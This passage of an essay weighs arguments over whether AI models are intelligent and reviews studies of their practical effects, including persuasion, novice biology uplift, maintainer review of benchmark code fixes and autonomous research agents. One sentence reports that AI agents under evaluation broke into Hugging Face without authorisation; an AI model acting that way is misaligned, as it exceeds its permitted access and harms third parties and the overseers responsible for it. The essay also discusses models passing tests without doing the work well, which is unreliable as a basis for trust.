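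If models only imitate, they should fail wherever the text they learn from leaves out what matters. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example in Leiter Reports. Judges' written opinions cite facts and legal doctrine, but he thinks politics or views on social policy actually decide some cases. Models learn from the opinions, and he says researchers have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. One of his readers objected that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

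Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, says that the comparison between people and models fails from the start. He argues that we have no alternative explanation of human thought, whereas we know that a model works by statistically predicting the next token, which he considers a sufficient explanation of its behaviour.

This repeats the "only statistics" complaint, which doesn't explain why a model gets one problem right and another wrong. We also know a good deal about how evolution built the brain and how neurons fire, and nobody thinks this rules out intelligence. In Johnson's article, Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would accept evidence that a model's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can account for. If the mechanism means everything the trained network does, no machine could meet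 that standard, however intelligent it was. Block's objection to the lookup table is better because he identifies a fault in the mechanism, namely that it is too simple.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects inferring the best explanation at all. He compares AI to stage magic. We don't weigh the evidence on whether the magicians Penn and Teller have real powers, because we know that they use sleight of hand. He thinks we also know that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance is only a better trick. The comparison assumes that we know which methods can produce intelligence, as we know that sleight of hand can't produce magic. In Feser's theory, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. But a critic who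 doubts that a physical process in a computer can do these things has to explain how a physical process in a brain helps people do them.

### The charge of a double standard

Chen and colleagues accuse their critics of demanding more evidence from machines than from people. They argue that we accept people's behaviour as evidence of intelligence without inspecting what produces it, so we should do the same for machines.

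We do consider how people produce seemingly intelligent behaviour when we have a reason to. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones must either win one game and lose the other or draw both. He scores one point out of two without knowing any chess strategy, and everybody stops calling him a genius once they learn his method. An examiner who finds a phone in a candidate's pocket also reconsiders the candidate's marks. Maudlin asks for the same caution with machines, so his objection isn't a double standard.

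Other critics do apply one, and the psychologists' distinction between competence and performance helps to identify them. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction, and that a fair comparison has to allow for the different limits each works under. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the harness kept deleting its reasoning.

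Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two kinds of bias in favour of people. The first is treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability, without asking whether something else caused the failure. When people fail, we allow that they may have been tired or misread the question. The second is dismissing a model's success merely because it reached the answer differently from how a person would.

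A critic can avoid the second bias and still consider mechanism, but has to say what the unfamiliar method can't do. If a procedure gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, it's no objection that it doesn't add as we do. The claim that a model subtracts any number that follows the word "but" is a serious objection, because it predicts mistakes that a tester can look for. Some researchers have also begun to look for such methods inside models.

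A fair standard has to discount some successes as well as excuse some failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that what models say is sometimes badly aligned with what they do as agents. Someone who explains perfectly how to drive and then hits a wall may have slipped, or may know only the theory. We would watch a person drive a few more times before deciding, so counting only a model's explanation would be a double standard in its favour.

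### Disagreements about facts and about words

If people agree on everything a model can do, how it learned to do it and how it works inside, but still disagree about whether it is intelligent, they probably disagree about what "intelligent" means rather than about the facts.

The dispute over independence is of this kind. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't set their own goals, but say that intelligence doesn't require it. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. In the Daily Nous discussion, Will Conner replies that a generally intelligent system plausibly must form new goals in new situations. The two sides agree about what the models do but differ over whether to call it general intelligence. Much of the dispute about the two chess masters is also about words, since nobody denies that models need far more text than children.

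The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* makes this criticism of the *Nature* article's title. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others, a pattern that doesn't fit on a single scale of intelligence. If they are right, people who agree about what a model can and can't do can still disagree about whether it is "human-level", because they weigh its abilities differently.

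Other disagreements are about facts, and more evidence could settle them. Researchers can test whether models become less confident when the evidence is poor, whether a model that has read only judges' opinions can predict what judges do, and whether a model's skill carries over to tasks it was not trained for. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect worse results on all of these tests than the *Nature* article does, and either side could be wrong.

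Searle and Feser would also still disagree with the *Nature* article even if everyone agreed about what a model does and how it works, but they would deny that the disagreement is only about words. They think there is a further fact about whether the system grasps the meaning of what it writes. Whether or not they are right, a saturated benchmark isn't evidence on either side of that question.

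## Why practical effects may not depend on the answer

People who ask whether AI is intelligent often want to know something more practical, such as whether it will take their jobs or help criminals. One reply is that they can skip the question about intelligence, because many effects follow from what AI systems do, however they do it. A stronger version is that nothing practical depends on whether a system got its scores through general ability, memorised answers, shortcuts or narrow training.

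### Submarines and swimming

People who make the strong claim usually cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, he called the question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was complaining that the founders of computing had confused the field about its own subject, partly by comparing computers with brains. He gave no further argument, but the comparison is clear enough, since a navy can find out how deep and how far a submarine goes without deciding whether to call its movement swimming.

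The comparison supports only a weaker claim, though. A diesel-electric submarine runs on batteries under water and needs air to recharge them, while a nuclear one can stay down for months. The two might do equally well on a two-hour dive. The navy doesn't need to decide whether submarines "swim", but it does need to know which kind of engine a submarine has to plan a long voyage.

Governments have mostly followed Dijkstra in leaving the word aside. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for policymakers, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. This is sensible, since policymakers have to act before philosophers agree. But even this approach has to consider some of the rival explanations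 for high scores. Bengio and colleagues warn that contamination can inflate scores, so they can't read capabilities directly from benchmark results.

### When the output is enough

The practical effects of AI may not depend on how it works. If a patch repairs a bug, the program works for its users whether the model reasoned its way to the fix or remembered it. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20% to 30% faster, which could be measured without knowing how the assistants work. But the effects still have to be measured. In another study they cite, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it was speeding them up.

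Persuasion is a clearer case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's view on a British political issue or get them to donate to charity. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a control conversation on a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

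In the charity experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p. The extra money was equally useful to the charity whether or not Claude understood what a charity is.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. None of this requires understanding the issues better than the debaters did.

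The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

An AI system's output can also cause harm whether or not the system is intelligent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face without authorisation, and Hugging Face had to deal with the breach regardless of whether the agents were intelligent.

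These cases establish the weak claim. They don't show that practical effects follow from high scores, because a benchmark measures only how a system performs on the tasks it contains.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models beat experts on several biology benchmarks, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. This led to fears that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory.

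The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a lesson in using language models, but no protocols or help from other people. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

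| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The cell culture result narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit than against any benefit.

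Part of the problem was the models' own mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment. A model could understand biology perfectly and still be unable to teach that skill in writing. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

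### Code that passes the tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a program checks whether a model has fixed a bug. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the fix and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them.

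Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had adopted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model would get an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the automatic tests. Some rejected fixes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. The opposite error, in which a good fix fails the tests, was rare in this sample. METR had maintainers review some failed fixes for 27 bugs, and they found a good fix for only one of them.

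METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the result shows that a score of 60% on the benchmark didn't mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's bugs without help.

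### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's economic definition of AGI makes performance at paid work the standard, and two benchmarks from October 2025 try to measure that performance directly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their work. Graders rated the leading model's work as good as or better than the professional's on just under half of the tasks.

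Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as designs and animations. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept.

Both benchmarks measured economically valuable work in the same month, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks come with the relevant files and require one well-defined product, usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many freelance projects take longer and require visual or specialist software, and one serious flaw can make the result useless to the client. A model could therefore write an excellent report but fail to produce a usable animation.

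These launch scores are over a year old and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap between the tests is more informative than either score. Progress has also been uneven. GPT-6 Astra, for example, lost on the 44-occupation test.

### Research without an answer key

Research is one of the most valuable things AI might do and one of the hardest to mark automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

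The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they used to check their drafts identified many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

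Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question, which they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so Claude's harness probably hadn't caused them. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the study can't show how far the agents were below an ordinary researcher working at that speed.

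### More code, few more releases

Even work that is good enough may have little effect if the rest of the process can't keep up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, these developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

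They think this is because people still have to do other parts of the job, such as reviewing the code, and can't do them much faster. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and infinite for two identical brands of petrol.

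A simple example shows how much an elasticity of 0.25 can matter. Let A be the amount of coding and H the amount of other work, both set to 1 before AI. If the two count equally, the standard formula for output is

Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If coding rises by 180%, A becomes 2.8. With H still at 1, output rises to 1.24, a gain of 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but they give a result not far from the 30% increase in releases.

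### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this sort of delay across the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products. Methods can improve within months, but products can take decades to spread because people have to change their habits, organisations their procedures and institutions their rules. The spread is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

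Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first got little benefit from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers to take advantage of a small motor at each machine. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, even a system with undoubted general intelligence would change most workplaces slowly. They also helped run the study of AI-written research papers, so it isn't independent support for their view.

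The number of people using AI can grow quickly even if organisations are slow to change how they work. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as a user, while a bank that redesigns its lending around AI has to satisfy its regulators, staff and customers first.

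Slow adoption also limits some effects much more than others. A hospital that declines to use AI systems can still be the target of an intrusion carried out with one. One campaign with a persuasive chatbot can reach many voters even if no other organisation uses one. We should therefore expect some harms to arrive before most of the productivity gains.

### A refund system that looks for one word

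The strong claim fails if the rival explanations predict different behaviour in situations people care about. Suppose a shop refunds faulty goods but not unwanted ones, and wants software to decide refunds from customers' letters. It tries two systems on 1,000 old letters, half of them from people with faulty goods. Each system gets 95% right. One works out what the customer means and makes occasional mistakes. The other approves a refund whenever the letter contains the word "faulty".

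The shop then introduces an online form that asks, "Was the item faulty?" Customers answer "No, not faulty, just the wrong colour" or "Yes, faulty", so the word "faulty" appears in every online claim. The system with the general method still gets about 95% right. The other system approves every online claim, so it is right only for the half that are genuine.

| Share of claims made online | General method | Shortcut |
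|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 95% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% |

As long as every claim arrives by letter, the shop has little reason to care which system it bought. Once most claims come through the form, the difference could cost it a lot of money. The shop could have found the shortcut earlier by reading the 50 letters that each system got wrong, or by adding "not faulty" to some letters from people who had changed their minds.

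A defender of the strong claim could reply that the shop only needs to predict behaviour, which it can do by trying both systems on the new form. But somebody has to realise that the form might matter, and whoever designed it was probably not thinking about the software. Knowing how a system reaches its answers helps people predict the effects of changes that nobody has thought to test.

The reply works better against Searle's question about understanding. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, and differed only in whether they understood the letters, the shop could safely ignore the difference because it would not affect the refunds. People might still care about it for moral reasons.

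### Working without supervision

When a person reviews each step, a system's weaknesses matter less, because the reviewer can catch a bad decision before the next step depends on it. METR expects many of the fixes that maintainers rejected would improve with feedback. The research agents had no human supervisor, and their early decisions to test ideas on tiny datasets spoiled the rest of their work.

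Narrow optimisation for work that a program can mark would explain why the agents were good at engineering and poor at judging research. A general ability that was too weak for the job would also fit this pattern, since people also find judging research harder than routine programming.

The two explanations predict different results on easy questions of judgement, such as whether a survey of six friends is enough to decide a town's bus timetable. A system with weak general ability should get these right and fail only as they become harder. A system skilled only at work that a program can mark should get some of the easy ones wrong too. A manager who wants to leave an agent alone for a week needs to know which explanation is true, because easy work isn't necessarily safe to delegate to the second kind of system.

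### Forecasting from trends

Forecasting from rising scores assumes that whatever raised them will keep producing useful work at the same rate. In METR's comparison, the models gained 9.6 points a year less under the maintainers' standard than under the automatic one. If that continued for two years, a forecast based on the tests would be about 19 points too optimistic. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points and shrinks when METR includes only the models that were the best at the time. But one would expect such a difference if developers were partly optimising for the tests.

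Forecasts of economic effects depend even more on how general the ability is. In the example with coding and other work, multiplying coding alone by 2.8 raises output by 24%. If AI also multiplied the other work by 2.8, output would rise by 180%. A narrow coding skill and a general ability could produce the same score on a programming benchmark but lead to very different amounts of new software. A coding score also can't show how far current progress will extend to fields with less training data, where performance is harder to assess, and Bengio and colleagues say this is unclear.

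### Trusting answers that nobody checks

The explanation for a model's success matters least when its answers can be checked easily and reliably. A mathematician who has a Lean proof can accept it without knowing how the model found it. Most people who consult a chatbot have no comparable way to check its answers. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. The novices in the biology trial had a similar problem, because recognising a wrong DNA sequence takes some of the knowledge they were hoping to get from the model.

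Someone in this position has to rely on the system's record on expert-marked questions. How far that record applies to a new question depends on what produced the right answers. If the system has a general method, success on varied questions is a reason to trust it on a new one. If it mostly recalls published answers, the same record is a reason to trust it on textbook questions, but not on a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.
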